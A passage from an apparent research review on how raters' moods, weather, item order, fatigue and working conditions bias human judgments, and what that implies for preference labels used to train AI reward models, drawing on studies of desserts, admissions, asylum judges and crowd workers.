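Mayer, Gaschke and colleagues (1992), in *Mood-congruent judgment is a general effect*, asked people about matters other than themselves and relied on participants' existing moods. They found mood-congruent judgment in all three studies. With this effect, a happy participant would, for example, think good weather more likely than a sad participant would. The first study, with 202 people, covered a variety of specific emotions, and the second, with 1,065, covered a variety of tasks. The third tested 524 people from across a state, outside the laboratory.

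These samples are far larger than those of the 1983 experiments, and natural moods are closer to the moods raters have at work. But Mayer and colleagues did not assign the moods. Someone who is cheerful on the day of a study is often cheerful in general, and such people may expect good weather whatever their mood. The results are therefore good evidence that mood and judgment are correlated across many subjects, but weaker evidence that changing a particular person's mood would change their judgment.

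Experiments that assign moods suggest that mood affects judgments most when the thing being judged doesn't provoke a clear reaction. In 1982, Isen and Shalker showed people slides of local scenes and found that a pleasant mood raised ratings of neutral slides more than ratings of clearly attractive or ugly ones. In 1992, Miniard, Bhatla and Sirdeshmukh found that mood affected ratings of peanut butter's taste more when the taste was ambiguous than when it was plainly good or bad.

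Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues (2016), in *The Arithmetic of Emotion*, describe a similar result from an experiment on charity. They put people in a good or a bad mood and asked for a donation. People in a good mood gave more when the recipient was an unidentified victim, but mood made no difference when the recipient was a named person in a photograph. They argue that an unrelated mood has little influence when people have a strong, definite reaction to the recipient.

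*Ambiguity Processing Bias Induced by Depressed Mood Is Associated with Diminished Pleasantness* (2019) adds a possible mechanism. Participants judged whether an ambiguous cue signalled a punishment. Those put in a sad mood found the cues less pleasant than those in a neutral mood did, and people who found the cues less pleasant were more likely to expect punishment. The pattern was about as strong for naturally low moods. This fits the idea that people use feelings as information, but the experimenters varied only mood, not pleasantness, so something else could explain the link between pleasantness and expecting punishment.

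If these results carry over to comparisons of AI responses, the rater's mood should have little effect on the choice when one response contains an obvious mistake, and a larger one when both are competent and the rater has no strong view.

### When a good mood lowers a rating

People in a bad mood sometimes give higher ratings than people in a good mood. In one experiment that Västfjäll and colleagues review, people rated funny film clips higher after a film that had put them in a bad mood than after one that had put them in a good mood. They seem to have compared the clips with the film they had just watched. Psychologists call this a *contrast effect*.

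A single experience can raise one rating and lower another. Schwarz, Strack and colleagues had students answer questions in either a pleasant or an unpleasant room. Students in the pleasant room were more satisfied with their lives as a whole but less satisfied with their own housing. The pleasant room improved their mood, which raised their rating of life as a whole, but their housing seemed worse in comparison with the room.

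Raters see one response after another, so they can compare each with the ones before it. A run of brilliant replies may improve a rater's mood and still make the next ordinary reply look dull. When a rater chooses between two ordinary replies, this contrast affects both equally if the rater compares both with the earlier ones, but it may not if the rater compares only one. For example, a joke that follows several better jokes might lose to a plain answer it would otherwise have beaten.

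The effect of mood also depends on the question people are asked. Leonard Martin and colleagues found that people who felt happy while reading a sad story could conclude that it was a poor sad story. Schwarz and Clore reply that the good mood still made the story seem enjoyable, which is a fault in a story meant to sadden. On either explanation, a cheerful rater may mark down both of two eulogies when asked which is more moving, but might have marked both up if asked which was better written.

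Overcorrection is a third way the effect can reverse. People who suspect that a mood is distorting their judgment sometimes adjust for it, often too much. Schwarz expects this mainly when they have no other information to use. A rater who knows a lot about tax law can ignore a bad mood and assess the advice, but one who knows nothing about it may decide that the mood has made both answers seem worse than they are and rate them too generously.

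Treating mood as a single scale from bad to good also misses differences between emotions. Lerner and Keltner found in 2000 that fear and anger affected people's judgments of risk differently, although both are unpleasant. In the same year, DeSteno and colleagues found that sadness and anger had different effects on people's estimates of how likely sad and infuriating events were. Raters who are angry about their pay might therefore label differently from raters who are sad, even if both groups report equally bad moods.

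Strong emotions may bias judgment less than the moods they leave behind. An angry person generally knows what the anger is about, and so is less likely to mistake it for a reaction to something else. Schwarz and Clore suggest that anger may affect unrelated judgments most after it has faded into an irritable mood with no obvious cause. If they are right, a rater who argued with someone at breakfast might give more biased ratings at eleven than at nine.

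### Rating someone else's work

Judging another person's performance is closer to what raters do than judging one's own life. Researchers who study such ratings distinguish *leniency*, the tendency to rate everyone too high, from accuracy. Suppose three essays deserve 3, 5 and 7. A lenient examiner who gives them 4, 6 and 8 gets every score wrong but gets the order and the gaps between the essays right. An examiner who gives each of them a 5 gets the average right but doesn't distinguish between them, and so would have to guess in a paired comparison, where the lenient examiner would make no mistakes.

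Razzaq, Iqbal and colleagues (2016) studied leniency in *Occurrence of rating distortions and ratees' fairness perceptions per raters' mood*. They recruited 110 undergraduates, of whom 88 negotiated as buyers and sellers on video and 22 rated the performances. Raters inflated their ratings when they were in a pleasant mood or liked the person, and deflated them when they were in a sad mood or didn't like the person. Negotiators who received inflated ratings thought the process fairer than those who received deflated ones, so complaints from the people being rated would be a poor way to find the errors.

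With only 22 raters, a few unusual people could have strongly influenced the result. The distinction between mood and liking is still useful, because a mood can affect everyone the rater judges, while liking is directed at one person. A rater who likes one negotiator more than the other will also favour that negotiator in a comparison, and a rater who has grown fond of one model's style would likewise favour that model.

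Evidence on accuracy is harder to interpret. In *Mood, categorization breadth, and performance appraisal*, Sinclair (1988) examined accuracy separately from the ratings. He also examined what people remembered and the *halo effect*, the tendency to let an overall impression influence ratings of separate qualities. According to Schwarz, Sinclair found strong evidence that a sad mood reduced halo, which fits the theory that sad people attend more to details.

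Halo can change which reply a rater prefers. Suppose one reply about train times is friendly but sends the user to the wrong platform, and the other is curt but correct. A rater strongly prone to halo may assume that the friendly reply is also accurate, and choose it. If good moods increase halo, cheerful raters would reward friendliness more than gloomy ones do, and the reward model would learn to score it higher. But this prediction is several steps removed from the evidence, which comes from ratings of people rather than choices between texts. Reducing halo also wouldn't necessarily make raters more accurate, because good qualities do often go together and a rater who ignored that would sometimes be wrong.

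### Choosing between two items

The four experiments by Qiu and Yeung are the laboratory studies most similar to preference labeling, because participants had to choose between options. Qiu and Yeung suspected that mood might not cancel out of a choice, because people attribute their mood to the first option they evaluate and therefore discount it when they evaluate the others.

In the first experiment, 131 students in Singapore spent about 20 minutes writing about an event that made them happy or unhappy. They then looked at photographs of three mango desserts, one at a time, for five seconds each. The experimenters varied the order of the desserts. Of the happy students, 49% chose the first dessert they saw, compared with 26% of the unhappy students. Happy students also rated the first dessert higher than unhappy students did, but mood made no significant difference to ratings of the other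 two.

Qiu and Yeung repeated this with two desserts and 55 students. The first dessert was chosen by 69% of the happy students and 38.5% of the unhappy students. In the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between the desserts' scores therefore differs by about 1.27 between the two groups, roughly ten times the 0.12 in Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's illustration. The sample was small, so the true difference in the percentage choosing the first dessert could plausibly be anything from about 5 to 56 points.

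In an experiment with 100 students, the desserts had different flavours, and the students knew they would learn each flavour only when they saw its photograph. The effect of mood shifted to the last dessert, which 48% of the happy students and 26% of the unhappy students chose. Qiu and Yeung think the students waited to judge until they had all the information, and then started with the dessert they had just seen.

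Qiu and Yeung tested this explanation with another 211 students, telling some to judge each of two desserts immediately and others to wait until they had seen both. Among those who judged immediately, happy students leaned more towards the first dessert than unhappy students did. Among those who waited, happy students leaned more towards the second, but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Qiu and Yeung wondered whether telling people not to judge had made them more likely to do so. In the last experiment, they told some students that the photographs were for a memory test, then unexpectedly asked them to rate the desserts, starting with the second. Among these students, the happy ones again leaned more towards the second dessert.

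So a mood with no particular connection to either option can still affect the choice between them, here mostly by changing people's opinion of the option they evaluated first. The direction of the effect depended on when people formed an opinion, which is hard to predict for raters. Two replies differ in content, like the desserts with different flavours, so a rater might read both before judging. But a long first reply gives the rater time to form an opinion before starting the second.

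Shuffling the order of the responses would prevent most of the damage to a reward model. Suppose every rater is happy, and raters choose the reply in the favoured position 69% of the time when two replies are equally good, which is equivalent to adding 0.80 to that reply's score. A reply that should win 70% of the time would win 84% in the favoured position and 51% in the other. With shuffling, it would win about 68% on average, so it would still be ahead, but by slightly less than it should be. If the developer always put the new model's reply in the favoured position, however, that model would win 69% of comparisons with an equally good rival.

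These figures are probably too high for ordinary working days. Participants had just spent 20 minutes reliving an important event. On a scale from −10 to 10, the happy group in the first experiment averaged 4.95 and the unhappy group −3.14. Few raters' moods change that much between batches of labels. In a 2020 meta-analysis of mood-induction methods, Joseph and colleagues found average effects on mood of 1.59 for negative moods and 0.91 for positive ones, both large by the usual convention. Qiu and Yeung had no group in a neutral mood, so they can't tell how much of the difference came from the happy students and how much from the unhappy ones.

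Participants who guess the purpose of an experiment may also give the answers they think the experimenter wants. In *Does mood really influence comparative optimism?*, Drace, Desrichard and colleagues (2009) argued that methodological limitations cast doubt on earlier evidence that good moods make people more optimistic about their own prospects relative to other people's. They designed a procedure to reduce the pressure to give expected answers. The choice experiments are less vulnerable to this problem than experiments with a single rating, because happy students in Singapore would have had more trouble guessing that they were expected to prefer the first dessert.

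Qiu and Yeung studied the effect of an option's position, so they chose desserts that other students had found equally appealing and didn't test whether happy people prefer a different kind of dessert. The corresponding question for a reward model is whether a cheerful rater likes warmth, jokes or reassurance more than a gloomy one does. To answer it, an experimenter would have to assign moods at random and then have people choose between warm and plain replies of equal quality, shown in shuffled order.

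## Mood in the records of interviewers, judges and large surveys

The effects of mood may also be detectable in records of real decisions. Researchers can't randomly assign moods to judges, but they can match the dates of thousands of decisions to weather records and compare outcomes on rainy and dry days, when the cases should otherwise be similar. They can use a home team's defeats in the same way.

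This method lets researchers study experienced people making decisions that matter, often in larger numbers than a laboratory could recruit. Its main weakness is that nobody measured the decision-makers' moods. Weather is only a *proxy*, or stand-in, for mood, and it may hardly change mood or may affect decisions in other ways. Analysts also make many choices, such as which weather variable to use and which cases to leave out, and if they try enough combinations, one will eventually produce an impressive result by chance.

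### Rain and medical school interviews

In 2009, Redelmeier and Baxter published an analysis of 2,926 candidates for the University of Toronto's medical school. Interviewers had scored each candidate from 0 to 20, and the average was 16.31 on rainy days and 16.49 on sunny ones. If rain made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 4% of the time (p = 0.042).

The p-value and the sample size are enough for a rough estimate of *d*. A p-value of 0.042 means that the gap was about 2.03 times its standard error, which is the typical size of the chance variation in it. Measured in standard deviations of the individual scores, the standard error depends only on the numbers of candidates in the two groups:

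standard error of d = sqrt(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

If half the candidates came on rainy days, each group had 1,463 people and the standard error of *d* is 0.037, which multiplied by 2.03 gives a *d* of about 0.08. If only a fifth came on rainy days, *d* is about 0.09, and if a tenth did, it is about 0.12. With a *d* of 0.08, a randomly chosen candidate from a sunny day would outscore one from a rainy day about 52% of the time. A difference this small matters mostly to candidates near the cut-off, and about 100 a year scored within 1% of it.

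If the p-value was calculated as though candidates were independent, it is too low, and the evidence for even this small effect is weaker than it looks. Everyone interviewed on one day had the same weather, and probably many of the same interviewers. If 50 candidates came each day and their scores had an intraclass correlation of just 0.02, the design effect would be 1.98 and the p-value would rise to about 0.15. Rain could also have affected the candidates, who may have arrived wet and late and given worse answers.

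If rain did make the interviewers harsher, it may only have caused a common shift, which would cancel out of a preference label.

### Clouds and the value of good grades

If mood changed which qualities people reward, the effect would not cancel out. In *Clouds Make Nerds Look Good* (2007), Simonsohn looked for such a change in 682 applications to an American university. Two reviewers read each application, usually on days with different cloud cover, and recommended admission or rejection. The first reviewer also scored the applicant's academic, social and special qualities on short scales.

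Cloud cover did not affect those scores or the overall rate of recommendations, but it did change how much each score counted toward a recommendation. On cloudy days, an extra point for academic quality added about 1.8 to the log odds of a recommendation, and an extra point for social quality added 1.1. On clearer days, the figures were 1.5 and 2.4. If two applicants differed only in that one was a point better academically and the other a point better socially, reviewers would tend to favor the first on a cloudy day, by 0.7 in log odds, and the second on a clearer day, by 0.9.

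The clear-day figures come from only 261 recommendations, and the difference in academic weight is small enough to be due to chance. Simonsohn's stronger test compared the two reviewers of the same application, which removes differences between applicants. The reviewer with the cloudier day gave more weight to academic quality and less to the other two kinds, and a pattern this strong would very rarely arise by chance (p < 0.0001). Average cloud cover on the same calendar dates in the previous four years didn't predict the recommendations, so the season probably wasn't responsible. But most of the information in this test comes from only 119 applicants, the ones the reviewers disagreed about.

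Simonsohn estimated that, on average, a one-standard-deviation change in cloud cover altered an applicant's chance of a recommendation by 2.7 percentage points, and a change from the clearest sky to the cloudiest altered it by 11.9. Both figures average the size of the change, regardless of whether it helped or hurt the applicant, so chance errors in the estimated weights inflate them instead of cancelling out.

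Mood is only one possible explanation. A gloomy reviewer may concentrate on the details most relevant to the decision, but clouds may also remind people of reading and studying. In an experiment that Simonsohn describes, people who had seen a cloudy forecast were better at completing words such as "book" and "student". If a reminder like this changed a rater's choices, asking about the rater's mood wouldn't reveal it.

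### Sunshine and life satisfaction

Surveys offer much larger samples. Feddersen, Metcalfe and Wooden (2015), in *Subjective wellbeing*, matched 96,472 answers from an Australian survey to the weather at the place and time of the interview. The same people were interviewed about once a year, so the researchers could compare each person's answers in different weather. Sunshine one standard deviation above average raised life satisfaction by 0.012 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The answers had a standard deviation of 1.52, so the effect is a *d* of about 0.008.

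Feddersen and colleagues call the influence of weather robust, and a joint test of all their weather variables is statistically significant (p = 0.005). Simonsohn describes the effect in the same survey as basically zero. The two descriptions are compatible because a very large sample can detect an effect too small to matter for most purposes. In *Subjective Well-Being*, an earlier version of the paper, Feddersen, Metcalfe and Wooden (2012) compared the best and worst weather in their records and estimated a difference of 0.32 points, less than a fifth of the difference in the 1983 telephone experiment. Having another adult in the room during the interview raised the Australian answers by 0.04 points, more than three times as much as the extra sunshine.

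Other large studies have found little or no effect of weather. Lucas and Lawless found no effect on life satisfaction among about a million Americans. Barrington-Leigh and Behzadnejad (2017), in *The impact of daily weather conditions on life satisfaction*, found a statistically significant effect that was small compared with major social and economic influences. Dolan (2025), in *Can sunshine make you happier?*, reports that people in a large Chinese study were slightly more satisfied on sunnier days.

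Simonsohn considered three differences in design that might explain why the surveys didn't reproduce the 1983 result:

- The original researchers chose days when the weather should have had an unusually strong effect. But people weren't especially happy on the first sunny days of spring. The difference came from unhappy answers several days into a rainy spell, when the weather was much like the day before. Lucas and Lawless also checked unseasonable days and days unlike the recent weather, and found no larger effects.
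- Australians answered many other questions first, and might already have blamed their mood on something else. But the students in 1983 had also been awake for hours before the telephone rang, judging their classes and their friends.
- A national sample might give more varied answers than students do, which would hide an effect. In fact, the Australian answers varied less.

Simonsohn's case about weather and life satisfaction is convincing, but the surveys never measured mood, as Schwarz objected, and this limits what they can show about it. Lucas's reasoning about the laboratory experiments applies here too. Suppose a change in mood of one standard deviation moves the answer by 0.15, as the large laboratory replications roughly suggest, and extra sunshine improves mood by 0.05. The extra sunshine would then move the answer by 0.0075, almost exactly the Australian result. A stronger link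 between weather and mood and a weaker one between mood and judgment could produce the same figure.

Weather seems to be a poor way to change mood. Yarkoni (2015), in *the mysterious inefficacy of weather*, notes that temperature, rain and humidity don't appear to shift people's moods much, although most people are convinced that they do. Ettema, Friman and colleagues (2017), in *Season and Weather Effects on Travel-Related Mood and Travel Satisfaction*, found effects of temperature and rain when 363 Swedes reported their moods by smartphone before and after commuting. But the commuters had just travelled through the weather, while most raters work indoors.

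The same multiplication makes it seem doubtful that mood explains the Toronto result. At 0.15 per standard deviation of mood, rain would have to lower the interviewers' mood by about half a standard deviation to produce a *d* of 0.08. Either interview scores are more sensitive to mood than life satisfaction is, or chance and the rain's effect on the candidates themselves account for much of the gap.

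Feddersen and colleagues also found that weather had no detectable joint effect on answers to any of nine narrower questions, about matters such as health, housing and free time. They suggest that people rely on their mood when a question is hard to answer, as Forgas would predict, but acknowledge that the order of the questions could also explain the difference. Among men, the effect of weather seemed to fade with experience of the survey. If labelling works similarly, mood would affect novices asked which reply is "better overall" more than experienced raters asked which one follows the instructions.

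### Temperature and asylum

The longest dispute over this kind of evidence concerns American immigration judges. Heyes and Saberian (2019), in *Temperature and Decisions*, analysed about 207,000 asylum cases from 2000 to 2004. They estimated that judges granted asylum 1.07 percentage points less often when the day was 10°F (5.6°C) warmer, a drop of 6.55% from the average rate, even though the courts had climate control. They considered this consistent with known effects of temperature on mood and willingness to take risks. The result also passed some sensible checks, such as finding almost no relationship between the decisions and the temperature a day earlier or later.

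Spamann (2022), in *Comment on "Temperature and Decisions"*, went through their data and code and found a series of errors. The court in Arlington, Virginia, had weather from Arlington, Texas. The daytime averages used Greenwich time. Every case from 2001 had dropped out because a measurement of carbon monoxide was missing. The data also counted applications as refused when the applicant had withdrawn or abandoned them, which made up 27% of the total. Spamann corrected the problems in stages:

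| Cumulative change | Cases | Change in grants per 10°F, in percentage points (standard error) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original analysis | 206,924 | −1.07 (0.27) |
| Correct locations and local time | 202,963 | −0.67 (0.27) |
| Nearby pollution readings only, keeping cases without them | 248,587 | −0.48 (0.24) |
| Only cases that a judge granted or denied, with fresh data | 138,938 | −0.39 (0.36) |
| Years 1990–2019, with hearing dates | 606,754 | +0.30 (0.13) |

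After the corrections, the estimate for the original years was about the size of its standard error, and with 30 years of cases it changed sign. The longer record rules out an effect as large as the original one, but Spamann doesn't conclude that heat makes judges generous, because a more cautious calculation of the uncertainty gives a range that includes zero. Spamann also examined about 472,000 federal sentencing decisions and found that a 10°F difference in temperature changed the chance of prison by 0.12 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.16 to 0.35.

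Heyes and Saberian replied in *Correction to Temperature and Decisions* (2022). They accepted several corrections and acknowledged that the finding didn't extend to the longer period, but they described their main results as "qualitatively unchanged". That description depended on newly excluding Chinese applicants, who made up about a quarter of the cases. Many of these applicants had used a special route for people fleeing forced sterilisation or abortion, and Heyes and Saberian argued that judges decided such claims by different and clearer criteria. The estimate was −0.97 (standard error 0.48) without the Chinese cases and −0.37 (standard error 0.38) with them.

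Roodman (2025), in *Opinion on the Replication Debate over Heyes and Saberian (2019)*, reviewed the exchange in the style of a judge's opinion and sided with Spamann. One judge never granted asylum to Chinese applicants and another did so 90% of the time, though judges should have treated these applicants alike if clearer criteria had left little discretion. The reply's method, applied to the Chinese cases alone, also produced a strongly positive effect of heat, which makes no sense if the judges had no room to be influenced.

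Heyes and Saberian had supported their original finding with California parole decisions. Roodman obtained four more years of those records. The corrected estimate was −3.57 points per 10°F for 2012–15, but only −0.42 for 2016–19, with a standard error of 0.78.

Roodman concluded that the only viable explanation for all the results was "filtration", the selection of striking findings somewhere between the first analysis and publication. This can happen unintentionally, for instance because journals prefer positive results. The analysis included nine measures of weather and pollution, and related papers by Heyes and co-authors had presented pollution as the cause and temperature as a control. Roodman knew of no plan registered in advance committing them to temperature.

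With nine independent measures that have no real effect, the chance that at least one looks significant at the usual 5% level is 37%. That alone doesn't easily explain the first estimate, which was almost four standard errors from zero, but much of that estimate's size came from the mistakes. The revised estimate was only two standard errors from zero and needed an exclusion that nobody had proposed beforehand. Roodman's conclusion therefore seems right for the asylum cases, but it doesn't settle whether heat affects courts elsewhere. Studies in Texas and India found harsher outcomes on hot days, and one in New South Wales found essentially no effect. *Temperature and convictions*, the Indian study, points out that heat may change how witnesses, defendants and prosecutors behave, and that judges may be reacting to those changes.

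Sports results avoid some of these problems, since they don't affect how comfortable a courtroom is. Chen and Loecher (2016), in *Mood and the Malleability of Moral Reasoning*, report that immigration judges denied 1.4% more asylum petitions on the day after their city's professional football team lost, and that federal judges gave 0.6% longer prison sentences. But they didn't measure the judges' moods either, and many judges presumably don't follow football. A later version of the paper, *Mood and the malleability of moral reasoning* (Chen and Loecher, 2025), used machine learning and found that sports scores and daily temperature helped to predict sentence length. A variable can improve predictions without having a consistent effect in one direction, so this result is compatible with Spamann's finding that sentences didn't change overall on warmer days.

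### Searching preference logs

A developer could try the same approach by matching the time of each preference label to the weather or a football result in the rater's city. The developer could easily repeat some of the errors in the asylum data, because a log may use Greenwich time or list the vendor's office as the location of a rater who works from home.

Timestamps can also mislead when people choose when to record their decisions. Heyes and Saberian used the date on which a case closed. In 40% of the cases that judges decided, that date fell after the last hearing. Spamann suggested to Roodman that judges might postpone uncomfortable refusals and write them up on days too hot to go outside. Refusals would then be more common on hot days even if heat made no one harsher. Raters who choose their own hours could create a similar pattern by leaving difficult comparisons for rainy afternoons.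 Assigning prompts at random when raters log in would prevent this, but old logs may come from systems that let raters pick or skip tasks.

The developer would also have to choose which effects to test. Simonsohn's study suggests one candidate, which is that raters give more or less weight to features such as warmth or length depending on the weather. But testing ten features against five proxies for mood takes 50 tests, and two or three would look significant at the 5% level even if none of the effects were real. Trying different ways of measuring the outcome adds more tests. In *Are Sleepy Punishers Really Harsh Punishers?*, Spamann (2017) re-examined a claim that judges punish more harshly on the Monday after the clocks go forward. The result was significant only after a particular transformation of the data and restrictions on the sample, and a second measure of harshness gave the opposite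 result. To guard against this, a developer can choose one test in advance, or explore half the log and check any finding on the other half, much as Roodman did with the later parole decisions.

Even a careful search for an effect of weather on raters' choices would probably fail, because weather changes mood so little. Suppose a mood improvement of one standard deviation makes raters three percentage points more likely to choose the warmer reply, and sunny days improve mood by a tenth of a standard deviation. Raters would then be 0.3 percentage points more likely to choose the warmer reply on sunny days. An 80% chance of detecting that difference would require about 870,000 independent labels, split evenly between sunny and dull days. *HelpSteer 3* has about 40,000 samples. If raters reported their moods accurately, about 2,200 labels would be enough to detect the link between mood and choice,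 though the developer would still have to rule out that the replies had caused the mood.

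## Mood and working conditions among people who label data

Several researchers have asked paid annotators how they felt before giving them work, then measured their accuracy and engagement. They did not measure which of two AI responses the annotators preferred, so the results are better evidence of how mood relates to carelessness than of how it relates to preferences.

### Crowd workers' moods

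Most of the participants were *crowd workers*, people who do small tasks online for small payments. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, whoever posts a task can reject the finished work, and the worker may then lose the payment and future jobs. In 2019, Ujwal Gadiraju and Gianluca Demartini published an experiment on how workers react to rejection. Edixhoven, Qiu and colleagues (2021) report in *Improving Reactions to Rejection in Crowdsourcing Through Self-Reflection* that workers in pleasant moods did better at the tasks and that rejected workers felt the least joyful. Those who had narrowly missed the pass mark reacted worst. Showing rejected workers how they compared with others didn't help.

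Edixhoven and colleagues tried another remedy with 460 workers. Some answered questions about their own performance before they learned whether their work had passed. Among workers whose work failed, those who had answered the questions felt happier and more in control than those who hadn't. So both events at work and the way an employer handles those events can change annotators' feelings. But the experiment ended with the questionnaire about emotions, so it can't show whether rejected workers label the next batch differently.

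Qiu, Gadiraju and Bozzon (2020), in *Just the Right Mood for HIT!*, recruited 600 workers on the same platform. Each worker chose which of nine cartoon characters best matched their mood. About 74% chose a pleasant mood and 23% an unpleasant one, and the researchers left the few neutral workers out of the analysis. Each worker then did one of four tasks: looking up a shop's star rating on Google Maps, judging the sentiment of a review, copying distorted letters, or naming the animal in a picture. Some used an ordinary web page, while others used a chat window in which a program asked the questions in either a brisk or a deferential style.

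According to the abstract, workers in a pleasant mood produced results over 20% better, but this is the best case, from the shop-rating task in the chat window. With the brisk program, workers in pleasant moods got 68.2% of answers right and those in unpleasant moods 46.3%. With the deferential one, the figures were 63.3% and 43.1%. These gaps correspond to a *d* of 0.7 to 0.8, far above the 0.15 from the large laboratory replications. But each condition had only 50 workers, of whom perhaps 11 were in an unpleasant mood. The researchers also report no significant difference in accuracy by mood for the other three tasks. If they ran one test for each of the eight chat conditions, chance alone would produce two or more significant results about 6% of the time.

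The unhappy workers who looked up shop ratings on the ordinary web page averaged 76.1%, higher than the cheerful workers did in either chat. Unhappy workers therefore seem to have had trouble with the chat rather than the task. Qiu and colleagues suggest that people in a bad mood may not want to talk. This could matter for preference labels, because some developers, including Anthropic, have collected them in chat windows.

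Suppose the gap did carry over. Two replies are identical except that one contains a false date, which cheerful raters notice 68% of the time and unhappy raters 46% of the time. Raters who miss it choose at random. Cheerful raters would then pick the correct reply 84% of the time and unhappy raters 73%. If 23% of the raters were unhappy, the correct reply would win about 81% of the labels, and the reward model would learn a score gap of 1.48 instead of the 1.66 it would learn if all the raters were cheerful. It would penalize the error slightly too little but still score the correct reply higher.

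Mood may also affect how many labels each person contributes. In one condition of the review task, workers in unpleasant moods completed an average of 10.8 optional questions, compared with 7.2 for those in pleasant moods. In several other conditions, however, workers in pleasant moods said they felt more engaged. A developer who pays by the label could therefore get a disproportionate share of the data from unhappy raters.

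The researchers did not assign the workers' moods, so something else may explain the differences in accuracy. For example, skilled workers may be cheerful because they earn well on the platform. *Affect and creative performance on crowdsourcing platforms* shows that such comparisons can mislead. Crowd workers whom the researchers had primed to feel happy did better at creative tasks, but those who merely reported feeling happy did worse. If labelling resembled those creative tasks, the mood-based assignment system in *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* would select the wrong people.

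Studies of crowd workers don't all agree either. Mengdie Zhuang and Gadiraju found in 2019 that mood affected how engaged workers felt when searching for information, but they didn't find the same effect on performance.

### How one item affects the next

The material they label can also influence annotators. Shen, Lapedriza and Picard (2019), in *Unintentional affective priming during labeling may bias labels*, generated faces with expressions ranging from sad or angry to happy, and asked crowd workers to rate each one on a seven-point scale from extremely negative to extremely positive. In their most controlled experiment, workers saw a neutral face after two, three or four happy faces, or after the same number of unhappy ones.

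Labels shifted slightly towards the label given to the previous item. The correlation between a neutral face's label and the previous label was between 0.06 and 0.13, so the previous label accounted for less than 2% of the variation. Some of that may reflect generous raters, who give high scores to both faces, rather than carry-over.

Comparing ratings of the same neutral face after happy and unhappy runs avoids this problem. Depending on the length of the run, 50% to 58% of the neutral faces got a higher average rating after happy faces than after unhappy ones, and 31% to 43% got a lower one. With about ten ratings in each condition, the difference wasn't significant for any single face. Some faces consistently got lower ratings after happy runs, perhaps because a neutral expression looks gloomy after several smiles.

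Shuffling the items doesn't always remove the effect of earlier items on later ratings. When Shen and colleagues tried ten random orders, the correlation between the rating of a neutral face and the run of faces before it varied from −0.19 to 0.33. A project that uses only a few orders could easily get one with a strong effect. Workers also agreed with one another slightly more when they all saw the faces in the same order. If that difference is real, some of the agreement between workers comes from a shared bias.

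Shen and colleagues asked workers about their mood before each set of faces but did not report the results. The faces may have changed the workers' moods, or only their idea of what counts as a positive expression. Martinez-Lucas, Salman and colleagues (2025) take a view closer to the second in *Affective Priming in Emotional Annotations and its Effect on Speech Emotion Recognition*. They argue that people who rate emotional speech compare each clip with earlier ones, which become anchors.

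Carry-over can also make a label differ more from the ones before it. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), an annotator recalled that after several subjective texts in a row, they may have started looking for signs of objectivity and so rated the next text as more objective than they otherwise would have. This is one person's recollection, but it shows why a developer couldn't correct for carry-over by subtracting a fixed amount, since the effect can go in either direction.

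Raters judge both responses in a comparison after seeing the same earlier item, so if that item made them rate everything higher or lower, the effect would cancel out. Reading a distressing conversation might still change what a rater wants from the next reply, and none of these experiments tested that.

### Several hundred thousand search ratings

Microsoft pays people, whom it calls judges, to score web pages for its search engine, Bing. In *The Crowd is Made of People*, Thomas, Kazai and colleagues (2022) looked for human influences in this work, using hundreds of millions of labels in all and several hundred thousand for the analyses of time. The judges had read long guidelines and passed a test, and Microsoft audited their work. They were paid by the hour, so they had little reason to rush.

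Average scores on a 100-point scale varied with the hour, from 3.79 points below the overall mean to 2.71 above it. They were lowest between 2 and 6 a.m. and higher in the morning and early afternoon. The pattern remained after Thomas and colleagues allowed for differences between judges, so harsher people working at night don't fully explain it. This 6.5-point range is less than half the 15-point gap between a fairly harsh judge and a fairly lenient one (the 25th and 75th percentiles).

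The day of the week mattered less, and its effect differed by country. For example, American judges gave higher scores at weekends, and Spanish judges gave low scores on Mondays.

Mood is one possible explanation, because other researchers have found that people smile less when awake overnight and that the mood of Twitter posts varies over the day. But Thomas and colleagues did not measure the judges' moods, and tiredness could produce a similar pattern. Scores rose by about 1.09 points for every hour a judge worked without an hour's break. Judges also worked faster and gave more similar scores. Thomas and colleagues suspect that tired judges assume a page is adequate instead of checking it. Late at night, however, scores fell as the session went on. It is therefore risky to assume that tiredness always shifts preference labels in the same direction.

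In April 2021, a quality measure for part of Microsoft's search engine, which normally varied by about 0.1 points a day, fell by nearly 1.5 points almost overnight. The labels responsible came mainly from a few countries, and the measure returned to normal when Microsoft collected new ones. A major religious festival had begun in several of those countries around then, so the judges may have been tired or hungry, though Thomas and colleagues say they can't confirm this without interviewing them. If this explanation is right, the drop is a real case of the shared rater state that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk worry about, although the labels were single ratings.

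A rater comparing two responses reads both at about the same hour, so most of these shifts would cancel out of a preference label. But familiarity can favour one response. Judges scored each successive page from the same website about 0.5 points higher than the last, so the fifth page scored about two points higher than the first. Raters who see hundreds of replies from one model may similarly come to like its style, which would put a new model at a disadvantage.

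Microsoft had 1,000 untrained judges compare two pages of search results that were identical except that one had a glaring green background that made the text hard to read. When the green page was on the left, 32% preferred it, compared with 21% when it was on the right. Microsoft also collected over 50,000 labels on ordinary pairs from experienced judges, and among them being on the left added only about 2%. This suggests that practice reduces the bias, though the two groups also judged different kinds of pairs.

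### Pay, pressure and disturbing material

Recent evidence on the conditions of data work mostly concerns the industry as a whole. Wilson, Mair and colleagues (2026), in *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI*, surveyed 134 data workers in Kenya and found low pay and a lack of compensation for exposure to graphic content. They also review earlier research on annotation centres, where managers continuously measure speed, volume and accuracy and press workers to meet daily targets. Workers on online platforms report irregular hours, unpaid work and unstable incomes. Qiu, Gadiraju and Zheng (2025) examined the physical and mental health of crowd workers.

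The most serious psychological harm appears in studies of *content moderation*, in which people read or watch disturbing material to decide whether it breaks a rule. Wilson and colleagues cite reports of high stress, secondary trauma and symptoms like those of post-traumatic stress disorder. Most of this research concerns social media, but AI companies also need people to label violent or abusive text so that models can learn to avoid it.

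Choosing the better of two chatbot replies usually differs from content moderation because most prompts are harmless. A rater who compares recipes and spreadsheet formulas all day may be bored or badly paid but isn't watching violence. The same vendors often supply both kinds of labour, so low pay and tight targets probably affect preference raters too, but nobody has shown that these raters suffer the same trauma as moderators.

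### The strain hypothesis

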